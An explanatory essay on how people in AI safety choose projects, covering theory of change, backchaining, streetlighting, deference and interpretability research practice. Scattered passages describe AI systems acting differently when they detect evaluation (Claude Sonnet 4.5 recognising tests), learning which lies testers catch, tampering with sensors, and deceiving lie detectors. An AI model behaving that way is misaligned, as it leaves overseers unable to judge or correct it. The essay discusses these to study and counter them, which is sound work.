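# Backchaining from a theory of change versus moving fast in choosing AI safety projects

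## What do "theory of change", "backchaining" and "moving fast" mean in AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, which range from misuse by criminals to the loss of human control over AI systems. People in the field have to choose projects without knowing which ones will help, and they disagree about how much to think before choosing. Some recommend backchaining, which means starting from the goal, asking what would have to happen just before it, and repeating the question until you reach an action you can take now. Others recommend moving fast, because they think that doing a project teaches more than planning it and that there may not be much time. In this field, a person's "timelines" are their estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches some transformative level of ability.

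AI safety work falls roughly into technical research, policy and field-building. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI models behave as their developers intend, to test whether they do, and to understand what goes on inside them. Policy people write rules for AI developers and try to persuade governments to adopt them. Field-builders recruit and train others, often through fellowships in which newcomers do AI safety work under a mentor, usually for a few months. A training programme is a force multiplier, a project that aims to make other people's work more effective, so its value depends on what those people go on to do.

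In all of this work, the results that people can point to are many steps away from the goal. For example, ControlAI campaigns for binding regulation of very powerful AI. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the group gets the public's attention with advertisements and politicians' attention with cold emails, and then explains the risks to them. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign. For that support to lower the chance of catastrophe, someone still has to introduce a bill, lawmakers have to pass it, and the resulting law has to be enforced and actually restrain dangerous AI when it arrives.

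Technical researchers face a version of this problem too. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In a talk in late 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said that he wants to make artificial general intelligence go well but has no such system to experiment on. He therefore thinks through what a good outcome would require, picks one part of it to aim for, and finds a proxy task, a measurable task he can test now that stands in for a goal he cannot test.

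### Theory of change

A theory of change is an explicit account of the steps by which people expect their project to achieve its goal. The phrase comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. Carol Weiss, a sociologist, made the case for the idea in a 1995 article for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. Her former student Sharon Rallis writes that the article became a classic.

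Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* discusses neighbourhood anti-poverty initiatives, mostly funded by private foundations, that tried to improve services, housing, schools and jobs all at once. Evaluators struggled to tell whether these initiatives had worked, so Weiss proposed that they write down a programme's assumptions in fine detail and check them one at a time. Her example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people, where the assumption that training leads to jobs breaks down into about fifteen smaller ones. Young people have to hear about the scheme, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to turn up too, and teach something marketable. Afterwards there must be jobs with adequate pay in the area, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay. Any of these can fail, and Weiss thought this was why even the best schemes raised employment by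 only 5 to 10 percent.

Weiss wanted the theory mainly so that evaluators would know what to measure. Connell and Kubisch, in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives* (1998), also used it for planning. They said planners should settle the long-term outcome first, then the outcome that would have to come just before it, and so on back to the early outcomes. Only then should planners pick activities and ask what resources those activities need. In their view, a good theory is plausible, doable and testable. They reported that almost everybody can agree on the long-term goal, because it is so broad, and can name some early activities. People struggle with the steps in between, because nobody knows much about what leads to what.

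A written theory can be wrong. Birckmayer and Weiss reviewed six published evaluations of this kind and found none in which the original theory was completely right. The exercise was still useful in several of them, for instance by showing that parts of a programme were unnecessary.

The phrase came into AI safety from the nonprofit world, and people in the field now routinely ask anyone with a project, "what's your theory of change?" Nanda has some doubts about this habit. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that safety people love to ask how, concretely, a piece of work will lead to good outcomes, but that predicting the future is hard. The argument he finds most convincing for his own field, which is arguably a very short theory of change itself, is that people who understand a potentially dangerous thing are probably safer than people who don't.

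### Backchaining

Backchaining is a procedure that can produce a theory of change. The two often go together, but a researcher can also write a theory of change without backchaining. For example, she might start with a technique she already knows, do the project, and write a clear theory of change afterward. She chose the project by forward-chaining, which means starting from one's present skills and opportunities and asking what they could lead to.

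The terms "forward chaining" and "backchaining" come from computing. A program that chains forward applies its rules to the facts it has to derive new ones, while a program that chains backward starts with the statement it has to prove and looks for a rule that would imply it. Suppose a backchaining program has to determine whether an animal is green. It has a rule that frogs are green, so it checks whether the animal is a frog. Another rule says that anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog. If the program already has the facts that the animal croaks and eats flies, it can conclude that the animal is green.

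*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) presented one of the first programs to work this way, the Logic Theorist, as a model of how people solve problems. Given a theorem to prove, the program searched for a statement from which the theorem would follow, then tried to prove that statement. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the standard treatise on symbolic logic, storing each one it proved for later use. When the researchers erased those stored theorems and gave it one of the later theorems, it failed. After they restored a single earlier theorem, it found a proof in fifteen minutes. So working backwards went well when it could reach a result that was already known.

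Backchaining is different from backward induction, a method from game theory, though people in AI safety sometimes treat the two as the same. The *Theory of change* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists them as two names for one method. A small game shows the difference. Two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. Backward induction starts with every way the game can end and works back to solve every position. With one or two coins left, the player to move wins. With three left she loses, because whatever she takes, her opponent can take the rest. With four or five she wins by leaving three. Continuing this way gives the best move for every size of pile.

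Backchaining requires much less analysis than backward induction. A player facing five coins wants to take the last one, sees that she can do so if her opponent faces three, and takes two. She has found one route to one outcome without working out the other positions. In the coin game, she still finds the best move. With AI, nobody can list all the ways things might end, let alone work backward from each, so people can't use backward induction and backchain instead. Backchaining doesn't guarantee that the chosen move is the best one.

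### Swartz's defence-budget example

The essay on the subject that people in AI safety share most often is *Theory of Change* (2010), by the programmer and political activist Aaron Swartz. It isn't about AI; Swartz set out to explain why some people get things done and others don't.

Imagine, he writes, that you want a smaller American defence budget. Most people look at what they already know how to do and do it on that issue. A blogger writes a post, an academic publishes some papers. Swartz calls this a theory of action, and it is the same thing as forward-chaining. A theory of change, as he uses the phrase, runs the other way: you start at the goal and keep asking how, concretely, one achieves that. (He folds the account and the procedure into one term, which is probably why many people still do.)

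The defence budget shrinks if Congress passes a budget with less money for defence. Congress does that if majorities in the House and the Senate vote for it and the President signs it. Swartz suggests that politicians might vote for it because they think it is right, because they want to be re-elected, or because of something like peer pressure. Each motive calls for different work. An activist should organise voters in the right districts if re-election matters most, but if conviction does, someone has to persuade the politicians themselves.

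Swartz follows the persuasion branch by imagining that a member of his audience stops Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, in the hallway and makes the case. She would smile and nod but not be persuaded, because she has no reason to trust a stranger. The activist therefore has to find out whom politicians already trust and what would convince those people to make the case. After that, someone still has to draft a measure, get it introduced and keep enough votes to pass it.

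The blogger might well still end up writing, but she would write for a handful of people whose opinion a committee chairman respects, so the piece would be different from a Facebook post for her friends.

Swartz stops working backwards before he reaches anything a person could do tomorrow. He admits that getting there can take a while and may not be worth the trouble for a single blog post, but he criticises organisations that spend millions of dollars a year without trying. He then applies the same reasoning to his own plan to write a bestseller. In the comments, a reader named Seth Finkelstein objected that Swartz had overlooked the possibility that you work all the way back and find that nobody knows how to take the step you need.

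### Three meanings of "moving fast"

"Moving fast" is a looser term, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people using it to mean different things. It can mean choosing a project quickly, after little study of the alternatives, or executing one quickly, getting from idea to result in days instead of months. Critics also use it to mean executing carelessly, saving time by checking less.

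Nanda's advice to researchers in *My Research Process* (2025) touches on all of these. He wants people to act before they know the right next step, since waiting for certainty means never starting. He thinks beginners risk little by this because most of the value of their early work is in what they learn. This is an argument for choosing quickly, at least for small choices. Most of what he writes about speed, though, concerns execution. He advises testing code on a small model before running it on the target model, and looking for the experiment that would show with the least effort that a direction is doomed. He says speed isn't just a matter of long hours or cutting corners, and warns that sloppiness causes bugs that waste more time than it saved. He also estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough.

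A researcher can work quickly without being careless. For example, she can spend an afternoon on a crude test, as long as she treats the result as a hint and doesn't publish it as a finding.

How quickly someone chooses a project is largely independent of how quickly they carry it out. Someone can take two months to pick a project and finish it in three weeks, or pick one over lunch and work on it carefully for a year. People who argue that haste misdirects AI safety work are mostly worried about choosing too quickly. One common way to choose quickly is deference, which means adopting another person's or institution's view of what is worth doing without knowing the reasons for it.

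### Targeting and execution

Whether a project does any good depends on its targeting (how much it would help with the actual problem if it succeeded) and its execution (how quickly and how well people carry it out).

Nanda's talk gives an example from his own team of work that seems to have been done well but had a doubtful target. The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into pieces that a person can interpret. For the first half of the year, they tried to improve a measure of how well the technique could reconstruct that activity. He doesn't think he learned much in those months, because he couldn't tell from a better score whether the technique was useful for anything. When the team started asking what they could do with it, they found that it was quite good for coming up with unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour,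 but that much simpler tools were better for detecting or manipulating a concept the researchers already had in mind. The early phase looks a bit like streetlighting, which means working on what is easy to make progress on instead of what would help solve the problem.

Conversely, a well-targeted project can come to nothing if it is carried out badly. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the model appeared to have none because it could tell it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that suggested a test with its activity on prompts that suggested a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests. Nanda calls the method incredibly stupid and the work impactful. If another team picked the same question but mixed up the labels on its prompts, the method would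 appear to fail and the team would write it off.

Evaluators have distinguished implementation failure from theory failure since Edward Suchman did so in 1967, as *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* notes. In *The Essence of Program Theory*, Funnell and Rogers illustrate the difference with a scheme that hands out seven apples a week to keep people healthy. If nobody's health improves, the apples may never have arrived, which is an implementation failure, or people may have eaten them all without getting healthier, which is a theory failure. An evaluator who compares only the money spent with people's health cannot tell which happened.

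The two kinds of failure also differ in how soon people notice them. A researcher whose code crashes knows within the hour. A badly targeted project can be a hidden failure, meaning that it doesn't have its intended effect and the people running it don't notice. The code can run, the paper can come out and colleagues can praise it, and the team may never learn that it made no difference to the problem.

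## Why would haste lead to poorly targeted projects?

Some newer people in AI safety complain that people in the field, including themselves, move too fast. They agree that speed is good up to a point, but they think people in too much of a hurry end up with a poor theory of change and then carry out the project sloppily. Someone might start a project, such as a conference or some practical research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), because it might be a good idea and nothing about it seems obviously wrong. This gives the field more projects sooner, but the critics doubt that many of them do much to lower the risk of catastrophe.

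People can be quick without being sloppy, so the more interesting charge is that haste leads them to the wrong projects. That argument rests on four claims:

1. Some projects would do far more good than others.
2. Much of that difference depends on which project people choose, and not on how well they carry it out.
3. People get little evidence about whether they chose well, or get it late.
4. People in a hurry spend less time choosing.

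If all of this is true, people in a hurry will often pick a poor project and stick with it. The critics also have to assume that people who take longer choose better, which is probably the weakest part of the argument.

### Do projects differ a lot in value?

Suppose a researcher is choosing among ten projects. If nine are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 100, picking at random gets her about 11 points on average, while finding the best one gets her 100. If nine are worth 10 each and the tenth is worth 20, picking at random still gets her 11 on average, but finding the best one gets her only 20. So she might reasonably spend months on the choice if the best project is worth a hundred times as much as each of the others, but not much more than an afternoon if it is worth twice as much.

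AI safety projects probably differ greatly in value. To do any good, a project usually has to address a problem that matters, use a method that can work, and produce something that an AI company or a government will use. These factors multiply, so a project that does ten times better than another on each of them is a thousand times more valuable. Nobody can measure these differences, because the catastrophes the projects are meant to prevent haven't happened.

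However, people who have thought about the problem for years disagree about which projects are valuable. In *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that barely anyone was working on the core difficulties. He thought many of the roughly 300 alignment researchers at the time were doing theory with little connection to real AI models, and that most of the others were doing vaguely related work in the hope that it would turn out useful. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also wants technical people to work on the core problem, and wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* for those who do, but he doesn't especially recommend it. He thinks it is more important to stop research that makes AI more capable, and that finding ways to make humans more intelligent would be a better investment.

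The disagreement goes well beyond these two. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many held the traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more experts opposed those views than the interviewer had expected.

Another month of thinking is unlikely to lead a newcomer to the best project, but it might keep her from choosing a bad one. She could find out that somebody has already done the project, or that no AI company would use the result.

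### How much depends on the choice?

Good execution can't make up for choosing a project that doesn't serve its purpose. Suppose a team is worried that AI systems will one day deceive their developers, but it builds a filter that stops chatbot users from getting instructions for making bombs. Improving the filter to catch 99 percent of such requests instead of 90 might be well worth doing, but it wouldn't help with deception.

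The team could also change its mind. If it chooses a three-week project badly, it loses only three weeks. The choice matters more when it is hard to reverse, for example because the team has hired specialists or promised a funder a particular result. It can also influence later choices. Somebody who publishes two papers on filters will hear about jobs on filters, and will be better at that work than at anything else.

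The worry about haste is therefore more serious for someone founding an organisation or settling on a career than for a student picking her first project.

### Hidden failure

Haste does more harm in AI safety than in fields with quick feedback, because a badly chosen project is more likely to fail without anyone noticing. A web designer who isn't sure which of ten page layouts will sell the most shoes can put them all online and compare sales a week later, so she doesn't need a theory of change.

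In technical research, one reason is that good behaviour in tests can mean several things. Suppose a company trains a model not to lie, and the model then lies less in tests. It may have become more honest, it may have learned which lies the testers catch, or it may behave well only when it can't get away with misbehaving. Similarly, a safeguard may work on today's models because they can't yet get around it. Researchers can't test it on the systems that worry them most, since those don't exist yet.

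A field-builder who runs a training course can count how many graduates find jobs in AI safety, but she doesn't know what they would have done without the course, and she may never learn whether their work reduces AI risk.

Some bad choices are easier to spot. A team that plans to write a report for regulators can call a regulator and ask whether she would read it. Neel Nanda's team compared its interpretability technique with simpler tools and found that it was worse for some purposes. Checks like these often take days instead of years, and they can show that a project won't help to prevent a catastrophe, though they can't confirm that it will. People in a hurry may skip them and miss failures they could have found.

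### Do people in a hurry spend less time choosing?

Critics worry that people who hurry to carry out projects will also rush the choice of project, though haste in execution alone need not lead to poor targeting. In a community that admires people who get a lot done, a newcomer who spends two months reading may feel she is falling behind.

Short timelines add to the pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He says that someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years might feel that people need to act and can't be "standing around writing". The article describes how safety researchers built their own ways of training people and publishing outside academia to keep up with new AI models.

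It is less clear that people use the time well when they have it. One researcher who thought a lot about strategy and theories of change while getting into the field says it mainly left them stressed, confused and demotivated, because they kept wondering whether their work would be useless, though they also think it may have made them a better researcher.

People who don't take the time to work out a theory of change still have to choose a project. They may work on whatever they can make progress on, adopt the opinion of someone they respect, or help other people with their projects. The critics think people in the field do too much of all three.

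### Streetlighting

Streetlighting gets its name from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that's where he can see. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most people in AI safety are doing the same. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he calls a postmortem, he assumes this and tries to explain how it happened.

He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and have a few months to work on alignment. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to tell you what it knows even when you can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is so hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has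 some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him.

Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't made any progress on a problem that is likely to matter for human survival. But funders can easily see that he is making progress on something, and can hardly measure its effect on survival. If this happens to enough people, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not they are valuable.

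Bob needn't have chosen faster than Alice. The story would end the same way if they had both thought about it for a year beforehand.

Wentworth doesn't think this explains everything, because newcomers also drift toward easy problems on their own. In his example, Carol is working on the same problem as Alice when she realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. For instance, it might make a camera show a diamond safe in its vault when the diamond is gone. People then can't tell when something has gone wrong, so they can't learn from it or train the system to do better. Carol briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but she has no idea where to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier.

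Carol justifies her project afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that solving an easier version will still help a little. She may say that her work is only for near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems themselves. But Wentworth thinks that, most often, people like Carol don't ask whether their work is useful, because everyone around them acts as if it is. He adds that people at a workshop apparently also made up a simplifying assumption when they had to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in one attempt, and said the puzzle was impossible otherwise.

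Haste could make the flinching worse. If Carol has to show results by the end of the month, she has a good reason to drop a problem she can't start on. But she flinches within seconds, so she might do the same with a year to spare. Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He says that for some years people have come into alignment mainly through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks it takes roughly the ability of a physics postdoc to see how to start on the hard problems. He would recruit physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

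One of Wentworth's critics replied that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the big problem, and that about 90 percent were doing work that looked good by that standard. The critic had in mind people at organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and the Alignment Research Center, and thought researchers elsewhere were probably much worse. The critic said the researchers they knew were smart and cared about the problem, so they would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help. The critic also doubted that people flinch as Carol does, since researchers in this field win respect for pointing out important new difficulties.

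People on Wentworth's side answer that researchers seldom claim to have a solution, and instead say that their work could be a useful part of a bigger one. But if researchers don't know what the bigger solution looks like, they can't easily tell whether their part will fit.

An outsider has little evidence for judging whether the work is poorly targeted. Wentworth deliberately leaves out the argument that it is and refers readers to other posts, and his critic is vouching for friends.

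The work that people can make progress on may also be the right work, as Wentworth admits. Paul Christiano made an argument of this kind in 2016. He thought people could conceivably build artificial general intelligence without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that nobody would know how to align it, so he considered this case a natural priority for research. Researchers who accept his argument have a reason to work on systems like today's besides being able to make progress on them.

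One person who largely agrees with Wentworth concedes that the field would eventually solve alignment if everyone kept working under their own streetlight, but objects that this would take far too long. So this argument against streetlighting depends on time being short, which is also the reason other people give for hurrying.

### Deference

According to Morgan S (2026), Christiano's approach in *Prosaic AI alignment* became more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety, "even if people forgot the original arguments". A researcher who works on present-day systems because Christiano convinced her may, for a while, write the same papers as one who does it because everyone else does. But if artificial general intelligence turned out to require some fundamentally new idea, the first researcher would know that her reason for choosing the work had become weaker, while the second might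 not notice.

Benson-Tilsen makes this point about borrowed opinions in general. Someone who adopts another person's conclusion doesn't get the reasoning behind it, so they can't use the conclusion to settle more detailed questions or tell which new facts should change their mind. For example, a student might hear from a respected researcher that it is important to test AI models for dangerous behaviour. She can't use that opinion to choose between testing whether models help people make weapons and testing whether they deceive their developers. If the researcher later loses faith in tests because models have learned to recognise them, the student may carry on testing for another year.

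Newcomers to technical research often defer to whatever is popular. They say they want to work at Anthropic or Redwood because they would have the most impact there, but people in the field disagree about whether that is true and whether technical research is the best choice for newcomers at all.

Deference also makes opinions look better supported than they are. If ten people recommend a line of research and nine of them got the idea from the tenth, a newcomer has heard one person's judgement ten times. She may not be able to look up the reasons either. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. It also describes the field as more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer, so a newcomer who thinks she is following the consensus may be following one camp.

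Deferring can still be sensible. Someone with a job and a family has little reason to think that in a few evenings she'll do better than a careful analysis by a person who has studied the question for years. The field can probably also use good engineers and organisers who aren't interested in strategy. But if everybody defers, nobody develops the judgement that others rely on.

A middle option is for a newcomer to read one senior researcher closely for a few hours a week, until she can predict what that researcher would say about a new question, and why. She then adopts the researcher's reasons along with the conclusion. This takes much longer than asking around about what is important, so somebody in a hurry may just ask.

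### Force multipliers

The critics of haste also think that too many people become force multipliers, who train and support others instead of doing direct work. This can look like a better use of one's time, since one good course might produce ten researchers. It is also easier to get into, because a newcomer can organise a reading group next week but may need years to learn to do good technical research.

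Force multipliers need people whose work they can multiply, though. Imagine a field of 100 people in which each force multiplier adds 2 percent to the normal output of everyone who works on the problem directly. With no force multipliers, the field produces 100 units. With 25, the other 75 people produce 1.5 units each, so the total rises to 112.5. With 50, the total falls back to 100, and if everyone becomes a force multiplier, it is zero. The real figures are unknown, and the example leaves out recruitment, which makes the field bigger. But it shows that each person can have a good reason to become a force multiplier when there are few of them, and that the field can produce less if everyone acts on that reason.

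Force multipliers, such as training programs, also multiply mistakes. If trainees go on to work on the wrong problems, the training has led to more misdirected work, and the trainers are even less likely to notice than the trainees are.

There is little sign of a surplus, however. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the whole field as struggling to fill operational and field-building roles. Technical research has plenty of young researchers but too few senior people to mentor them, and mentors are force multipliers too. Some field-builders think that incentives draw ambitious young people into research even when it doesn't suit them, because there are well-known fellowships for researchers and few equivalents for programme managers or founders.

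*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that the scarcest generalists are senior operators and people with deep knowledge of AI safety. People who rush into field-building haven't had time to acquire that knowledge, so the field could have plenty of them and still be short of the generalists it needs.

### Explanations other than haste

People can also end up on poor projects for reasons that have little to do with haste. One is funding. Researchers who need a salary, collaborators or a lot of computing power can only do what someone will pay for. If they expect funders to decide what gets done, they have little reason to spend months working out what would be best. Researchers may also influence funders to some extent, since a large group of talented people keen on a neglected problem might attract money to it. But they would have to be keen on it before the money was there, and they would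 need another way to support themselves until then.

Hiring also encourages haste, because a fellowship and a paper look better on a CV than a hundred hours of hard thought. Some organisations try to correct for this by using writing samples, interviews and work tests. They still have to give some weight to a candidate's record, because somebody who has thought deeply about a problem may never have finished a piece of work.

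In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers readily understand it. He wants more people to work on illegible problems, especially by making them legible, and suspects that work on highly legible ones may even do harm. A researcher who needs to impress an employer can do so more easily with a legible problem, however long she takes to choose it.

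The selection that Wentworth describes with Alice and Bob can also change a field a lot in a short time, even if nobody hurries. Suppose 100 careful newcomers join, and half choose hard problems and half choose easy ones. Each year, 60 percent of those on hard problems and 20 percent of those on easy ones give up or lose their funding. After three years, about 3 people are left on hard problems and 26 on easy ones, so nearly nine in ten of those who remain are working on easy problems.

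AI companies can select ideas in the same way. Wentworth imagines the head of a company who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence and also needs a safety strategy. He talks to one safety thinker who believes that alignment is very hard and that nobody can race safely, and another whose view, loosely interpreted, allows racing. The company adopts a version of the second view and keeps racing, and people who join its safety team later may take that view for granted.

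These explanations call for different remedies. If haste is the main cause, people will choose better projects once they take more time. If Wentworth is right about skill, they will spend longer on the hard problems and still not see how to approach them. If selection is the main cause, slowing down might change very little. More people might choose hard problems after careful thought, but funders would still stop funding those who had no results to show.

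Haste may also partly result from these other causes. A researcher on a six-month grant hurries because she'll need results when she applies for the next one.

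## How do you work backwards from a problem to a project?

Suppose a newcomer has a month to choose her next project and nobody is pressing her for results. She could spend it working backwards from the problem. People describe the procedure in different ways, but it usually goes something like this:

1. Name the outcome you want.
2. List the few routes by which anyone could bring it about.
3. Pick a route and write down what would have to happen, link by link, until you reach something you can do yourself.
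4. At each link, name the people who would have to act.
5. Find the weakest link.
6. Test that link as cheaply as you can.
7. Compare the project with others you could do instead.

### A worked example

Say she is considering joining a team at a large AI company that tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Her goal is to keep advanced AI from wiping out humanity. She can think of two routes to it: people learn to build extremely capable AI safely, or they refrain from building and releasing it unsafely. With a list this short, she can quickly discard any idea that helps with neither.

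A test shows how dangerous a model is, but it helps only if someone then holds the model back or adds safeguards. That would probably be the company's senior managers, who are more likely to listen to their own testers than to outsiders, so she has a reason to join the company instead of testing its models from outside. The managers would have to be worried enough about biological weapons to delay a release, and the test she works on would have to give them information that matters to the decision.

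Events probably won't follow such a specific story exactly, but she is using it to check that there is at least one way her work could help, not to make a forecast. A specific story is also easier to criticise than a vague one. If she writes that her results will persuade this company to delay a release, a friend who used to work there can tell her whether it has ever done so, whereas nobody could tell her she was wrong if she wrote that they would "inform decision-makers".

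Naming the people who have to act can also change the project. Suppose someone wants to find cheaper ways to monitor AI systems for bad behaviour. When she writes out the chain, she will notice that AI companies have to adopt her methods. So she needs to work at one or get their attention, and she should find out early how much they would pay for monitoring.

### Which link matters most?

The newcomer can now estimate how likely each link is, assuming that the earlier ones hold, and multiply. The numbers below are invented.

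| What has to happen | Who has to act | Chance | Chance of the whole chain if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon | The company's developers | 50% | 0.8% |
| Her test reveals this when the company's other tests miss it | She and her team | 20% | 2% |
| Senior managers believe the result | Senior managers | 80% | 0.5% |
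| They hold the model back, or add safeguards that work | Senior managers | 10% | 4% |
| Nobody can get the same help from another company's model | Other developers | 50% | 0.8% |

The whole chain has a chance of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.004, or about 1 in 250, even though each link looked possible and two had even odds. That chance may still be worth a few years of someone's life if the harm is large enough.

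Some links leave much more room for improvement than others, even though halving any of these numbers halves the result. Making the managers certain to believe her would raise the total only from 0.4 to 0.5 percent, while making them certain to act would raise it to 4 percent. The product can also never be larger than its smallest factor, so even a brilliant test is unlikely to help if the company almost never acts on tests.

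The weak link is often also the one she knows least about. Suppose she is fairly sure that the managers have a 70 to 90 percent chance of believing her. Across that range, the total only varies from 0.35 to 0.45 percent. But if she can only narrow the chance of their acting to between 1 and 40 percent, the total could be anything from 0.04 to 1.6 percent. So she should look into that link before spending a week improving her test.

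She can do this with fairly little effort. She could read what the company has promised to do when a model fails a test, look for releases it has delayed, and ask people who ran earlier tests what happened to their results. If the company ignores such results, she could still work on reducing the risk from biological weapons by trying to get the company to commit in advance to what it will do if a model fails, or by taking her skills to a regulator who can force it to act.

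If she does take the job, she doesn't have to redo the whole chain for each new test, because most of the links will stay the same for months. She can just ask whether the new test would find something the others miss, and whether that would affect a release decision.

### A project that could help may not be the best one

A sound chain shows that a project could help, but a great many projects have one. For example, governments probably have to cooperate to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Politicians have to support that, and they pay some attention to the public. People are more likely to support something after hearing the arguments for it, so someone might decide to talk to her friends about AI risk. This reasoning is sound, and the conversations may well do some good, but she could also write to her member of parliament or make a video that ten thousand strangers watch.

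Some people picture such choices as an archery target. If the goal is a treaty between the United States and China, the two presidents are in the middle, their closest advisers are in the next ring, and the writers those advisers read are in the ring after that. Each step outwards might reduce influence by a factor of five or ten. Someone can try to move inwards, or stay in an outer ring and make many more attempts, as an organisation does when it puts thousands of people a year through a short course on AI risk.

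She also has to consider what would happen without her. Suppose the chain for the testing job has a 0.4 percent chance of working if she takes the job and a 0.3 percent chance if the next candidate does. Then she adds only 0.1 percentage points. A project that nobody else would do is a better choice even with a 0.2 percent chance of working, as long as it would prevent about as much harm.

For technical research, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) makes this comparison easier by giving a short theory of change for each line of work and an estimate of how many people are doing it. For instance, it estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now follows.

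### How the Google DeepMind team chooses projects

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has a link in its theory of change that nobody can test directly, because the AI systems it worries about most don't exist yet. In December 2025, after being disappointed with its earlier approach, the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains how it tries to choose good projects anyway and distinguishes focused projects from exploratory ones.

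A focused project starts from a theory of change. The researchers pick a problem whose solution would help lead to a good outcome, and they call this problem a North Star. They then look for a proxy task that they can work on with today's models. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it.

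Two researchers the team supervised wanted better control over what models learn in training. Training data can contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as hints that the model is in training. They wanted to stop a model from learning such a cue, so they gave themselves a task in which every training example contained one and they couldn't change the data. After several ideas failed, they found that they could block, during training, the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept. They changed datasets along the way, but the theory of change and the basic task stayed the same.

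The team checks a proxy task by asking whether succeeding at it would make them believe they had got closer to the North Star. The reconstruction score they had used for sparse autoencoders failed this check, because nobody knew how good the score would have to be for the technique to become useful.

An exploratory project starts with curiosity about what the team calls a robustly useful setting, a subject that looks worth studying for several reasons. One example is models that reason at length before they answer. Understanding them could help people work out why a model misbehaved and monitor future models. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind says such a project should have at least one somewhat plausible story about how it helps, but doesn't need one confident theory of change.

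The researchers then follow their curiosity for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks and recommends stopping every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end, the researchers have to find a proxy task that would show whether their insight is real. If they can't, they should normally drop the project, though they can extend the deadline once by another fixed period.

In one such project, two other researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was made from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's output, it also backtracked fairly well. This suggested that the base model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To check, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model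 only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They chose this task after having the idea, but the check could still have failed.

The team also mixes the two approaches by choosing a provisional proxy task, working on it for a few days, and then reconsidering. It often recommends this to people early in their careers, and did it when searching through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training. The researchers found the work much less productive before they had a North Star in mind.

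Some researchers prefer not to choose a task this early. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising tests, likes to explore a question until it understands what is going on, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One project that Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the assistant character, and could test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's team thinks this project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task from the start. But it points out that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and is among the first to look inside new models, where there is a lot left to find, whereas most newcomers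 have neither advantage.

### When the proxy drifts

A proxy task can stop being a good stand-in once people try hard to do well at it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when it becomes a target. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only works when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a set of such lies and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

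The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks. They should ask how the task could fail to measure what they care about, and try their method on different data. If the task no longer tracks the North Star, they should change it or choose another. When the best available task is very poor, the team would usually rather wait for better models to study.

Another safeguard is to avoid optimising for the most important measurement. When Lindsey's team stopped Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent. The researchers had to judge a change by whether it stopped the model from recognising tests, and only then look at how the model behaved. If they had searched for the change that produced the most misbehaviour, they would have learned little, because that change might just have made the model worse.

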